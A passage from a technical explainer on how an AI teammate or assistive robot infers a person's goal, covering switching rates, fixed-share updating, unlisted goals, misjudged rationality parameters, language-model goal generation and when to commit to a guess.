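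A switching rate makes the AI forget. Even when a step is equally likely under all the goals, the mixing moves the belief a fraction α of the way toward uniform. With α = 0.05, half the distance to uniform is gone after about 13.5 such steps. With two goals, a probability of 0.98 would drop to 0.74, although the person has done nothing to contradict it. The speed of forgetting also depends on what counts as a step. A robot that applied the same rate ten times a second would forget this much in 1.4 seconds.

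The next table shows how these effects change with α when there are two goals and each revealing step multiplies the odds by 7.39. Recovery starts after ten steps towards the other goal.

| α | Steps for the abandoned goal to pass 0.9 | Highest probability during a long walk to one goal | Uninformative steps until the belief fades halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | approaches 1 | never fades |
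| 0.01 | 4 | 0.999 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.996 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.983 | 3.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from setting the switching rate α above zero. A rate of 0.01 cuts the recovery time from twelve steps to four. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.2 saves no steps and makes the belief fade more than four times as fast. When steps are this informative, a designer who is unsure about α should probably choose a low value.

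### Fixed share

The mixing rule comes from research on forecasting. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied how to combine the predictions of several experts when the best expert changes over time. In their method, called fixed share, the forecaster keeps one weight per expert and increases the weights of those that predict well. Each expert then gives a fixed share of its weight to the others, so an expert that did badly in the past can quickly regain influence. In goal inference, each goal acts as an expert, and its likelihoods are its predictions of the next movement.

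Herbster and Warmuth proved a limit on what the forecaster loses by not knowing when the best expert will change. Suppose that there are n experts and that the best one changes k times in ℓ rounds. Compared with someone who always followed the right expert, the forecaster's additional loss is at most of the order of

k × log n + k × log(ℓ ÷ k)

Each change thus adds a limited amount of prediction error, which grows only slowly with the number of experts and the length of the sequence. The guarantee covers the quality of the predictions, so an AI that uses the method may predict a person's next steps well without working out exactly when they changed their mind.

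The original method shares weight only with the other experts, while the formula above also allows the person to pick the same goal again. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) uses this second version and describes its two extremes. When α is zero, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating. When α is one, the weights never change, so the AI would start from the same belief before every movement. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) lets the designer replace the uniform belief in the mixture with any prior. This helps if people who change their minds tend to pick some goals more often than others, but a uniform prior gives the best worst-case guarantee.

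Fixed share is also efficient. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that it is equivalent to assigning a weight to every possible sequence of experts, which here are goals. A ten-step trip with three goals has 59,049 such sequences, but the AI stores only three probabilities.

The switching rate can decrease over time. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a rate of 1 ÷ (t + 1) after step t, which is 0.5 after the first step and 0.1 after the ninth. If the goal never changes, the additional loss from allowing switches is at most log(t + 1) after t steps, so the model gives the observed movements at least 1 ÷ (t + 1) of the probability it would have given them without switching.

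Orseau and colleagues wanted to determine whether something that moves around a grid is better described as pursuing a goal or as reacting mechanically to what is in front of it. In one test, they made a triangle head for one balloon and then turn towards another. They scored each description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so a lower score means a better fit. The score was 30.3 for an agent that can switch goals, 64.5 for a mechanical device and 92.1 for an agent with a fixed goal. The path looked so inefficient for a fixed goal that, without switching, the mechanical description fitted better. The researchers drew this single path themselves, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs with people.

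A designer can also let the AI learn the rate at which the person changes goals. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method whose additional loss equals that of estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. The memory it needs grows with the number of experts (here, goals) times the number of rounds (steps), which would be small for three goals and a ten-step trip. But a single trip with at most one change of goal provides very little information about the rate, so the AI would need to learn it from many trips.

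### Changes of mind and errands

There is good evidence that human observers allow for changes of goal. In the 2009 experiment by Baker and colleagues, the model that best matched people's judgements had a switching rate of 0.25. Its advantage over the fixed-goal model came mostly from a few cases in which the dot went round the wall instead of through its gap. Participants then considered A nearly twice as likely as B, but switched to B as soon as the dot turned towards it. The changing-goal model also switched immediately, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier evidence.

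The fixed-goal model could only treat such detours as random errors. It matched people best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model. The lower β is a disadvantage for an AI teammate because it also slows learning from people who walk straight to their goal.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a whole path and asked which goal the dot had in mind at an earlier point. The changing-goal model correlated with their answers at 0.95, and the fixed-goal model at 0.57. However, the task favoured the changing-goal model. The fixed-goal model has to give the same answer for every point on a path, while the question suggests that the answer might vary. The best switching rate was 0.65, much higher than in the first experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to see changes of goal.

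A third experiment shows that a switching rate is the wrong explanation when detours keep going through the same place. In it, 23 people saw paths to a single marked goal. In some conditions, the dot started from different places but always passed through one particular spot, like someone who stops at the post office before going home. Participants then predicted its route from a new starting point. A model in which the dot can have a subgoal correlated with their predictions at 0.96. The changing-goal model reached 0.54, because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes. The fixed-goal model had almost no correlation with their predictions.

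An errand and a change of mind can look identical the first time. If the person in the grid walks almost to A and turns back, they may have given up on A, or they may have gone there to pick something up for B. The difference has little effect on where the AI should go next, but it matters for the following trip. Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the dots' movements, without using the participants' judgments. In all three experiments, the model that best explained the movements also best matched those judgments. After watching several trips, an AI could compare the models in the same way.

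Changes of goal also have causes that the AI may be able to observe. *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, by Ong, Quieta and Basura (2020), simulates a hospital in which a nurse handles tasks and emergencies as they come up. Their model keeps a probability for each intention and uses these to forecast where the nurse will walk, and they report excellent results with human players controlling the nurse. A constant switching rate would ignore useful information in such a place, because an alarm makes a change of goal much more likely at that moment and also indicates the new goal.

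### Which past actions still count

The remedies so far treat all old evidence the same way. In longer tasks, some of the person's actions toward the old goal may also serve the new one. For example, someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make stew will still use the vegetables. An AI loses this information if it forgets every earlier action, but if it remembers them all, it will look for a recipe that also explains the actions the person no longer needs.

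*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that tries to detect when a person's goal has changed. The robot keeps up to three sets of the person's past actions, each consistent with a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. As long as at least one set still fits some recipe, the robot assumes that the goal is the same. If none does, it concludes that the person has changed their mind. It then drops earlier actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remaining ones fit a recipe together with the latest action. After a change of goal, the robot is therefore more likely to keep the fetching of a common ingredient than a step that only one dish requires.

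The robot also chooses actions to find out the new goal sooner. It does the actions that many of the likely recipes need. Since no action can occur twice, this leaves the person with the more distinctive actions.

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with 30 recipes, which gives 870 ordered pairs of an old goal and a new one. The simulated people either kept their goal, changed it once, or changed it once and also made a mistake with probability 0.1 at each step. A task took 28.7 steps on average without mistakes. The main comparison was with Jain and Argall's 2018 method, a more general form of the switching rule above. It multiplies the likelihood of the latest action by a prediction based on the previous belief and the probability of each change of goal. Two other methods, designed for people with fixed goals, served as reference points.

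When the simulated people kept their goal, the new method and Jain and Argall's method both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task, earlier than the two reference methods. When people changed their goal, the new method identified the new goal sooner than the other three methods, was right more of the time, and needed few extra steps.

This is evidence that the complete system works better than a switching rule that relies only on watching the person, but it doesn't show why, because the new method differs from Jain and Argall's both in how it selects past actions and in how it draws out revealing ones. The simulation was also fairly simple, since the goal changed at most once, the person and the robot took turns, and neither could wait or repeat an action.

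In the only test on a physical robot, the human partner was one of the researchers. They started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method quickly detected the change and had the robot fetch oatmeal, while Jain and Argall's method didn't adjust until the last step. This was a single trial with a partner who knew how the system worked, so it can't establish how the method would do with other people.

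### Irrelevant actions

A person can do something that doesn't fit their goal without having changed the goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone making soup who picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate. The paper represents tasks as hierarchies, in which making soup breaks down into smaller tasks and finally into single actions. A 2018 method for such hierarchies could only accept or reject a goal. If no way of making soup included picking up a plate, that method would reject soup as the goal however well the other actions fit, which is the same problem as in the trolley example.

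The new method calculates the likelihood of a goal in three stages. It considers how the person might break the task down, then in what order they might carry out the actions, and then which of those actions the AI would have observed by now. The second stage includes irrelevant actions as extra items that the person could choose at any point. Each one lowers the likelihood of the goal, because the person had other things to choose from, but none can reduce it to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove both properties for a planning program that allows extra actions and always finds a plan if there is one.

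They had no such program, so they could only show how the older method fails. They took a case of someone making spaghetti carbonara and added a single action. When the person also put milk in a second pan, the older method's output was that the person was making vanilla pudding as well. When the person put spaghetti in a third pan, it returned no explanation.

Their larger tests contained no irrelevant actions and measured how well the method ranks goals. In a kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals, the new method ranked the true goal first in 10.5% of cases after a fifth of the actions, compared with 6% for the older method. After four fifths of the actions, the older method did better, at 91.5% compared with 80.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test data, in which the simulated cooks always follow the most efficient plan, an assumption built into the older method. The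 new method took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, and the older one took 5.1.

To save time, the method calculates probabilities for only the first five goals for which the planner finds a plan that fits the observations. Every other goal in effect gets a probability of zero. After a fifth of the actions, the true goal was among the five in only 22.3% of cases, though this rose to 99.8% after three fifths. An excluded goal can return later, because the method makes a new shortlist from all the observations each time. But an AI that committed early could easily be choosing from a list without the right goal on it, and its probabilities would not show that the goal was missing.

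### What the person has not done

An AI may also judge a goal less likely because the person has not yet done something the goal requires. This evidence is weaker, because the person may not have got round to it yet. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar problem by giving positive evidence more weight than negative evidence.

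In their game, a person and an AI take turns moving one token through a maze. They see different walls, but both know where the token has to go, so the AI infers which moves the person can make from each square, not their goal. For each move, it keeps one score for the move being possible and one against, both starting at one. When the person makes a move, the AI adds c⁺ to the score for that move and c⁻ to the scores against the other moves from that square. Its belief that a move is possible is the score for it divided by the sum of both scores. The weight c⁺ is always larger than c⁻, because a move the person makes is certainly possible, while one they don't make may be possible too.

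Chen and colleagues derive a condition that links the two weights, c⁺ and c⁻. At a belief of 0.5, for example, a c⁻ of 0.5 requires a c⁺ of 1.77. Seeing the person make a move would then raise the belief to 0.73, while seeing them choose another would lower it only to 0.40.

This idea doesn't transfer directly to the grid, where evidence for A over B is also evidence against B relative to A, so the two can't be weighted separately. It fits better where the AI keeps track of things that haven't happened yet. For example, if a person in a kitchen hasn't fetched milk, this should count only slightly against the goal of making oatmeal, especially early on.

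Chen and colleagues also tested their system with 18 students, who succeeded more often with the complete version than with two simpler partners. All three partners used the same weighted belief, so the differences came from how they planned, and the effect of the weighting itself remains untested.

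## When the person's real goal is not on the list or the model of the person is wrong

A floor or a switching rate protects only the goals on the AI's list. If the person is heading somewhere else, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one, because Bayes' rule divides each goal's product of prior and likelihood by the total for the listed goals. The probability of the goal that explains the person's movements least badly can therefore approach one, even if it explains them very poorly.

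Researchers usually assume that the list is complete. Elhadad and colleagues call this the standard formulation of goal recognition, as do Anschel and Keren (2026) in *WoRD*. *WoRD* also tests what happens when the assumption is false. Anschel and Keren simulated an agent travelling to one of two places, removed its true destination from the list, and added two places well off the route. The table shows the confidence that four methods assigned to their top goal, which was always wrong, at the end of 200 trips.

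| Method | Average probability of the top goal | Trips that ended with at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Online Waypoint Recognizer (hand-written model of motion) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simple rule based on distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| WoRD (learns typical paths from recorded trips) | 0.80 | 3% |

WoRD, Anschel and Keren's own method, rarely assigned a probability above 0.9. But it still gave a wrong goal a probability of 0.80 on average, so an AI with a lower threshold could easily have committed to that goal.

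Making the list longer can cause errors too. When Anschel and Keren kept both real destinations and added six irrelevant ones, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. WoRD also gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92 in 30% of its estimates, which never happened with the short list.

### A walk to an unlisted corner

Suppose the person in the grid is going to (0,0), the south-west corner, which is not on the AI's list. From (6,4) they alternate between moving west and south. The middle column shows the AI's belief with β = 1. The last column shows its belief when "none of these" is added to the list as a hypothesis.

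| Step | A, B, C | A, B, C, none of these |
|---|---|---|
| 1, west | 0.74, 0.10, 0.16 | 0.52, 0.07, 0.11, 0.30 |
| 2, south | 0.36, 0.05, 0.59 | 0.19, 0.03, 0.31, 0.46 |
| 3, west | 0.81, 0.01, 0.18 | 0.39, 0.01, 0.08, 0.52 |
| 4, south | 0.38, 0.01, 0.61 | 0.12, below 0.01, 0.19, 0.68 |

With only three goals on the list, the most probable goal switches between A and C at every step. After four steps, C has a probability of 0.61 and A has 0.38. Yet the probability of these four steps is only 0.0011 if the goal is C and 0.0007 if it is A. Someone who picked every move at random would take them with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.0039, which is 3.5 times the probability under C. The normalised belief does not show that C predicts the person's movements worse than chance.

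The AI can compare the listed goals with chance by including a "none of these" hypothesis in its belief. Under this hypothesis, all four moves are equally likely at every step, as they would be for a goal with a β of zero. It starts with the same prior as each listed goal, here a quarter. After four steps its probability is 0.68, so the AI should hold back, ask the person or look for other goals.

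The extra hypothesis, "none of these", does little harm when the real goal is listed. After four steps north, its probability is 0.05, and A and B have 0.47 each. When two of the four possible moves are efficient for a goal, each efficient step multiplies the odds of that goal against "none of these" by 1.76, and each wasteful step divides them by 4.2. A person who wastes more than about 28% of their steps will therefore eventually look like someone with an unlisted goal, even if they are on their way to A.

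### When an unlisted goal fits a listed one

Suppose the person is going to (0,4), due west, which is also missing from the list. Every step west is efficient for someone going to A. After two steps, A has a probability of 0.95 if the list contains only the three goals. If the list also includes "none of these", A's probability is 0.73 after two steps and rises to 0.97 by the time the person reaches (0,4). The AI can't discover its mistake until the person stops there instead of turning north. Even then, it needs a likelihood for standing still, which isn't one of the grid's four moves.

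*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the same thing happened with real people. The researchers asked twelve participants to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's list of things a person might care about included the cup's distance from a laptop on the table but not its distance from the person. Some participants chose paths that also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop, and from one of their paths the robot correctly inferred that none of its explanations fitted.

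More observations helped somewhat. When Bobu and colleagues combined all twelve demonstrations, the robot still rated the laptop explanation most likely, but with less confidence than in a test where the participants really were avoiding the laptop. An AI that sees only one trip to (0,4) has no other observations to combine with it.

### CASA: a separate β for each goal

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot steer the same machine. The paper's system, CASA, estimates a separate β for each goal on its list. A high β means that the person's input is close to the best way of reaching that goal. If β is low for every goal, the list is probably missing the right one.

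The estimate depends on how much the person's path so far has added to the cost of reaching the goal:

β for a goal = t × k ÷ [ 2 × (λ + extra cost) ]

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can steer, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite when the path is perfect. The extra cost is the cost so far plus the minimum cost to finish, minus the minimum cost from the start. Dividing it by time matters because even a good operator accumulates small errors.

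The robot then blends its own movement with the person's. The person's share of control is 1 ÷ β, using the β for the most likely goal. A β of 4, for example, gives the person a quarter of the control, and any β below one gives them all of it.

We can make a similar estimate in the grid by choosing the β that makes the observed steps most probable. For the person alternating west and south, the best β after four steps is 0 for A and about 0.13 for C, so the AI should not help with either goal. For the person walking due west, every step is efficient for A and the estimate of β has no upper limit, so CASA would share the blind spot described above.

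Zurek and colleagues first had a simulated robot arm follow an ideal path to a goal that was missing from its list of two. The probability assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A rule that divided control according to this probability gave the robot full control, which it would have used to pursue the wrong goal. CASA's estimates of β stayed low for both listed goals, so it left the person in full control.

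They then ran a study with 11 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, who steered a simulated arm with a keyboard because the pandemic ruled out a physical robot. The participants reached for a goal on the robot's list, reached for one that wasn't on it, and poured out a cup, a skill the robot lacked. Before each task they saw an example path. The researchers measured error as deviation from that path and effort as the number of key presses. They compared CASA with no assistance and with an older method, policy blending, which takes more control as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal.

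| Task | CASA compared with | Effort | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goal | No assistance | Lower (p < 0.0001) | Lower (p = 0.0013) |
| Listed goal | Policy blending | No worse, within 0.065 | No worse, within 0.26 |
| Unlisted goal and pouring | Policy blending | Lower (p = 0.0005) | Lower (p = 0.005) |
| Unlisted goal | No assistance | No worse, within 0.035 | No worse, within 1.4 |
| Pouring | No assistance | No worse, within 0.03 | No worse, within 4.5 |

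In both unlisted tasks, the correct path passed near a listed goal, and policy blending pulled the arm towards that goal while the person pushed back. In the pouring task, policy blending produced smoother movements than the other methods, but only because it forced people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

CASA can also add tasks to its list. Participants gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task, from which the robot learned a cost function. In both tasks, people needed fewer key presses with the new entry than without assistance. Their movements were more efficient in the pouring task, but not in the simpler one.

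Participants gave every method low ratings on the two unlisted tasks, except CASA after learning. Handing back control prevented harm, but participants did not find it helpful. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very clumsy operator pursuing a listed goal might look like someone doing a new task, as with the 28% limit in the grid.

### A misjudged β

Even when the right goal is on its list, an AI can be far too confident if its β is too high for the person it is watching. Suppose a person at (6,8), where A and B are tied, walks two steps west. With β = 1, the AI gives A a probability of 98%. If the person's true β is 0.5, each step should multiply the odds of A to B by only 2.72 instead of 7.39, and the correct probability is 88%. An AI that commits at this point will be wrong about once in eight trips, not once in 56 as its estimate implies.

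Assuming too low a β mostly delays the AI's decision. If the AI assumes 0.5 and the true value is 1, it gives A a probability of 88% after two steps, when 98% would be correct, and needs a third step to pass 95%. A low β also makes listed goals harder to tell from "none of these", because each efficient step multiplies the odds by 1.46 instead of 1.76.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry when robots learned what people wanted from demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop the robot. They proved that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true objective remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. Many earlier systems set β to one. When no good estimate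 is available, Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

A better solution is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave people known objectives and chose the β that best explained what they did. In the grid, an AI could use completed trips for this, because the goal is known once the person arrives. The designer can then estimate β directly from the share of steps that were wasted. Where two moves are efficient and two are wasteful, a β of 1 implies that people waste 12% of their steps, and a β of 0.5 implies 27%.

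In a study with seven people, fitting β led to better inferences than setting it to one when participants demonstrated what they wanted through awkward controls. Fitting made little difference when they compared two paths, which they did almost perfectly. The value of β thus depends on the task and the controls as well as the person. In simulations, fitting β also helped with people who were short-sighted but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen, so a single number can't represent every kind of systematic mistake.

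### People who seem to have no goal

A person may also wander, walk in circles or deliberately mislead an observer. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) argue that a goal recogniser's probabilities should become more equal when behaviour is inefficient for every listed goal. They prove that Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula does the reverse. If a detour adds the same cost for every goal, the formula raises the probability of the goal that was already most likely.

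The cause is the 1 in the formula's denominator, 1 + exp(β × Δ). When Δ, the cost difference, is small, the 1 lowers the leading goal's score more than it lowers the others. As the detour raises Δ for every goal, the 1 matters less and the gap widens. In one example, an agent walks efficiently towards one of three goals and then starts walking in a loop. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the leading goal 0.42 when the agent first reaches the loop, 0.47 after one lap and 0.48 on the tenth visit to the same square.

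Masters and Sardina dropped the 1 and let β fall as behaviour becomes less efficient. Each goal gets the weight exp(−β × Δ), where

β = R^γ

R = the highest value, over all goals, of [ cheapest cost from the start ÷ cheapest cost including the observed path ]

The designer chooses γ, which controls how quickly confidence falls. R is one as long as the path is optimal for at least one goal. With γ = 2, the leading goal in the loop example falls from 0.98 to 0.58 on the second visit and to 0.34 on the tenth.

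On a zigzag path, Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1 gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a little later, another goal more than 0.99. With the new formula, the same goals led with 0.63 and 0.60. Both formulas always rank the goals in the same order, so the change affects only how confident the AI becomes.

This only partly helps with an unlisted goal. When the person in the grid arrives at (0,0), the original formula with β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.98, and the new one gives it 0.76. R may be the more useful warning. It has fallen to 0.56 by then, because the shortest trip to A takes 10 steps and a trip through (0,0) takes 18. For the person walking to (0,4), R stays at 1 throughout.

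Masters and Sardina tested the formula on three paths they drew themselves, without human participants. They leave open how confidence should recover when someone starts behaving efficiently again. This matters for an AI teammate because a person who changes their mind halfway also ends up with an inefficient path to every goal.

### Generating goals during the task

These checks can all warn the AI that its list is inadequate, but only CASA's request for demonstrations supplies the missing goal. More recent systems use language models to propose goals while the person is working. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that does this repeatedly as a person steers it with a joystick. Given a description of the scene and the goals that the person has completed or rejected, the language model suggests new ones, such as opening an oven. The system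 keeps collecting suggestions until it estimates that 95% of further ones would be repeats. That figure measures how thoroughly the system has sampled the model's possible suggestions, which may still not include what the person wants.

The robot therefore has two safeguards. It caps every goal's probability at 0.95, and it gives the person full control when, for every listed goal, their input points away from the movement the robot would make. The walk to (0,0) would never trigger the second safeguard if the robot checked each step separately, because every step leads towards either A or C. Fu and colleagues average the input over one second, which makes this kind of pattern easier to detect.

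In the paper's study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to direct control and two other assistants. They spent less time steering with it, though they finished about as quickly and as often with direct control. One of the other assistants also used a language model to guess goals, but participants complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Generating goals isn't enough if the robot acts on a poor one. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes a related problem, which is that when models infer goals from images, their top-ranked goal often switches back and forth.

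*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), a method that generates possible goals and also asks questions. It is designed for a robot that takes turns with a person in a kitchen. The person starts with a vague preference, such as "something sweet and healthy". After each action, a language model revises the list of possible dishes, adding any that the person's actions now support and removing any that they no longer support. It also scores how well each dish fits the actions and the stated preferences. The robot looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes.

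BALI asks a question when

entropy of the belief > cost of interrupting × log n

where n is the number of possible goals. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all goals are equally likely. The rule therefore compares the cost of interrupting with the share of the maximum uncertainty that remains. After four steps north in the grid, that share is about 0.64, so BALI would ask if the cost were below 0.64. The cost jumps after each question and then falls steadily, which prevents a rapid series of questions. To choose what to ask, BALI calculates how much each question would reduce the entropy on average, treating all its possible answers as equally likely.

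Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking tasks with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. The tasks took 22.7 steps on average. The table shows how many unnecessary steps the robot added and how often its top guess was right.

| Method | Unnecessary steps | Top guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% |
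| Inference from dialogue only | 13.44 | 56.7% |
| Inference from actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% |

Without questions, BALI guessed the dish correctly only slightly more often than inference from dialogue did, but it added far fewer unnecessary steps. The true goal was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, so it could often do something useful without knowing which guess was right. Most of the improvement in its top guess came from asking questions, about two per task. Ghose and colleagues also report that BALI with questions made its last wrong guess 6 to 7% of the way through a task. This is hard to reconcile with a top guess that was wrong more than a fifth of the time.

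BALI still performs better when it is given the list of possible goals. Without questions, it added 1.92 unnecessary steps when the researchers gave it all 30 recipes, compared with 4.90 when it had to generate the goals itself. When they also gave it many recorded ways of making each recipe, the number fell to 0.12 without questions and to zero with them.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and their stated preferences always matched the recipe. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a physical robot with three members of their research group who had not worked on the project. One wanted "something quick" and began making a smoothie, but the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there. Another asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and when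 they chose the bowl, it inferred that they were making a salad. Each inference took 12 to 14 seconds, which would be too slow if the person didn't take turns with the robot.

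## Where to set the threshold for committing

Even an AI with a complete list of goals and a well-measured β has to decide when a goal's probability is high enough to act on. The right threshold depends on what the team gains if the AI is right, what it loses if the AI is wrong, and what it gives up by watching the person for another step, so no single figure, such as 95%, suits every case.

### Gain and loss

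Suppose that committing to the person's actual goal gains G and committing to a wrong one loses L, both compared with not helping at all. If the goal has probability p, committing to it is worth on average

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose that in the grid, meeting the person at the right place is worth six steps of the team's time, so G is 6. L is 12, the number of steps from A to B after a wrong guess. The threshold is then 12 ÷ (6 + 12), or about 0.67. Equivalently, the goal must be more than L ÷ G times as likely as all the others combined, which here means more than twice as likely.

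This one-shot rule is right if the AI has to commit now or never, but usually it can also watch another step before deciding.

### The value of one more step

Suppose the person has reached (6,8), where A and B are tied, and ignore the tiny probability of C. For simplicity, assume that each later step goes either left, towards A, or right, towards B, and that the AI can watch for any number of steps, with a penalty of 1 per step. With β = 1, someone going to A steps left with probability 0.881 and right with probability 0.119.

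As before, each revealing step multiplies or divides the odds of A to B by 7.39, so the belief depends only on the number of revealing steps towards one goal minus the number towards the other. One net step to the left gives A a probability of 0.881, and two give it 0.982.

At a probability of 0.982, committing has an expected value of 0.982 × 6 − 0.018 × 12, or 5.676. The AI should commit, because waiting is worth at most 5. Even if the next step revealed the person's goal with certainty, the AI would gain 6 and lose 1 for the wait.

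At 0.881, committing is worth 0.881 × 6 − 0.119 × 12, or 3.85, and the one-shot rule would approve it. If the AI waits instead, the next step goes left with probability 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.79. That takes A to 0.982, where committing is worth 5.676. With probability 0.21 the step goes right and restores the tie. Committing at a tie would lose 3 on average, so the AI pays for another step, after which either A or B is at 0.881. If W is the value of waiting at 0.881, the tie is therefore worth W − 1, and

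W = −1 + 0.79 × 5.676 + 0.21 × (W − 1)

The solution is W = 4.14. Waiting is better than committing by about 0.29, so the AI should watch for another step even though A is already well above 0.67. If the AI could start from any belief, not just a tie, it should commit at about 0.90 or above.

The next table compares AIs that start from the tie and commit after different amounts of evidence.

| Net revealing steps before committing | Probability of the chosen goal | Average wait in steps | Average value |
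|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 2.53 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 3.92 | 2.04 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

If the threshold is too low, the AI acts on chance movements. An AI that commits after one net step is wrong about one time in eight. Raising the threshold makes the AI more certain, but eventually the extra certainty is worth less than the time it takes. An AI that waited for five net steps would do worse than one that never helped.

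The person may also arrive before a cautious AI has decided. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that a confident prediction may be impossible until the person has nearly reached the goal, which leaves little to help with. Someone who takes the shortest route to A through (6,8) has five steps left when the probability of A passes 0.67, four when it passes 0.95, and two when it passes 0.999. With a switching rate of 0.05, the probability would never pass 0.999.

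The best threshold in the table is sensitive to the penalties for waiting and for mistakes. The AI should commit at 0.881 if the penalty for each step of waiting is 1.2, or if the penalty for a mistake is 9 instead of 12. A designer who can only guess at these penalties can still calculate a probability above which waiting is never worthwhile. Perfect information would improve the result by at most (1 − p) × (G + L), so the AI should stop watching once this is below the penalty for a step. Here that happens when p exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ 18, or 0.944. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) uses the same limit in its decision rules. They accept a hypothesis once its probability reaches one minus the inverse of the penalty for a mistake, where that penalty is expressed as an equivalent number of observations.

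### Wald's sequential test

Statisticians studied when to stop collecting evidence long before roboticists did. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories, where each further inspection costs money. The test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester multiplies a running ratio by the observation's likelihood under the first hypothesis and divides it by the likelihood under the second. The test ends when the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one.

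The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. If the AI may choose A wrongly 5% of the time and B wrongly 5% of the time, the upper limit is about 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 and the lower limit is 1 ÷ 19. With equal priors, the running ratio is the odds of A to B. One revealing step raises the odds to 7.39, which is still below 19, and a second raises them to 54.6. A 5% target therefore requires two net revealing steps. Because the second step takes the odds well past 19, the actual error rate is 1.8%.

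Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. In the grid, an AI could instead always watch three steps and go with the majority. This also meets the 5% target, with an error rate of 3.9%. But it makes about twice as many mistakes as the sequential test and takes longer, since the sequential test needs 2.53 steps on average.

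When there are two goals and each observation carries the same penalty, the best strategy always has the form of Wald's test. The calculation above and the 5% target both happen to give a threshold of two net steps. Wald's test takes the acceptable error rate as an input, while the calculation derives it from G, L and the penalty for waiting.

The proof assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true throughout, that the tester knows the likelihoods, and that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. All of these assumptions can fail when a person walks across a room. The person may change their mind, the AI may have misjudged β, and each step often depends on the one before. For instance, someone who has to go round a wide cabinet may take two steps west for a single reason, but the AI would count them as two separate pieces of evidence and put the odds of A at 54.6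 to 1.

*Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) is about finding tests that stay close to optimal when observations depend on each other or change in distribution. Its results apply as the permitted error rates approach zero, so they are only a loose guide for an AI that accepts a 5% error rate and commits after two or three steps. The designer would also need a correct model of how the person's steps depend on each other, and getting that model right is the hardest part.

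### More than two goals

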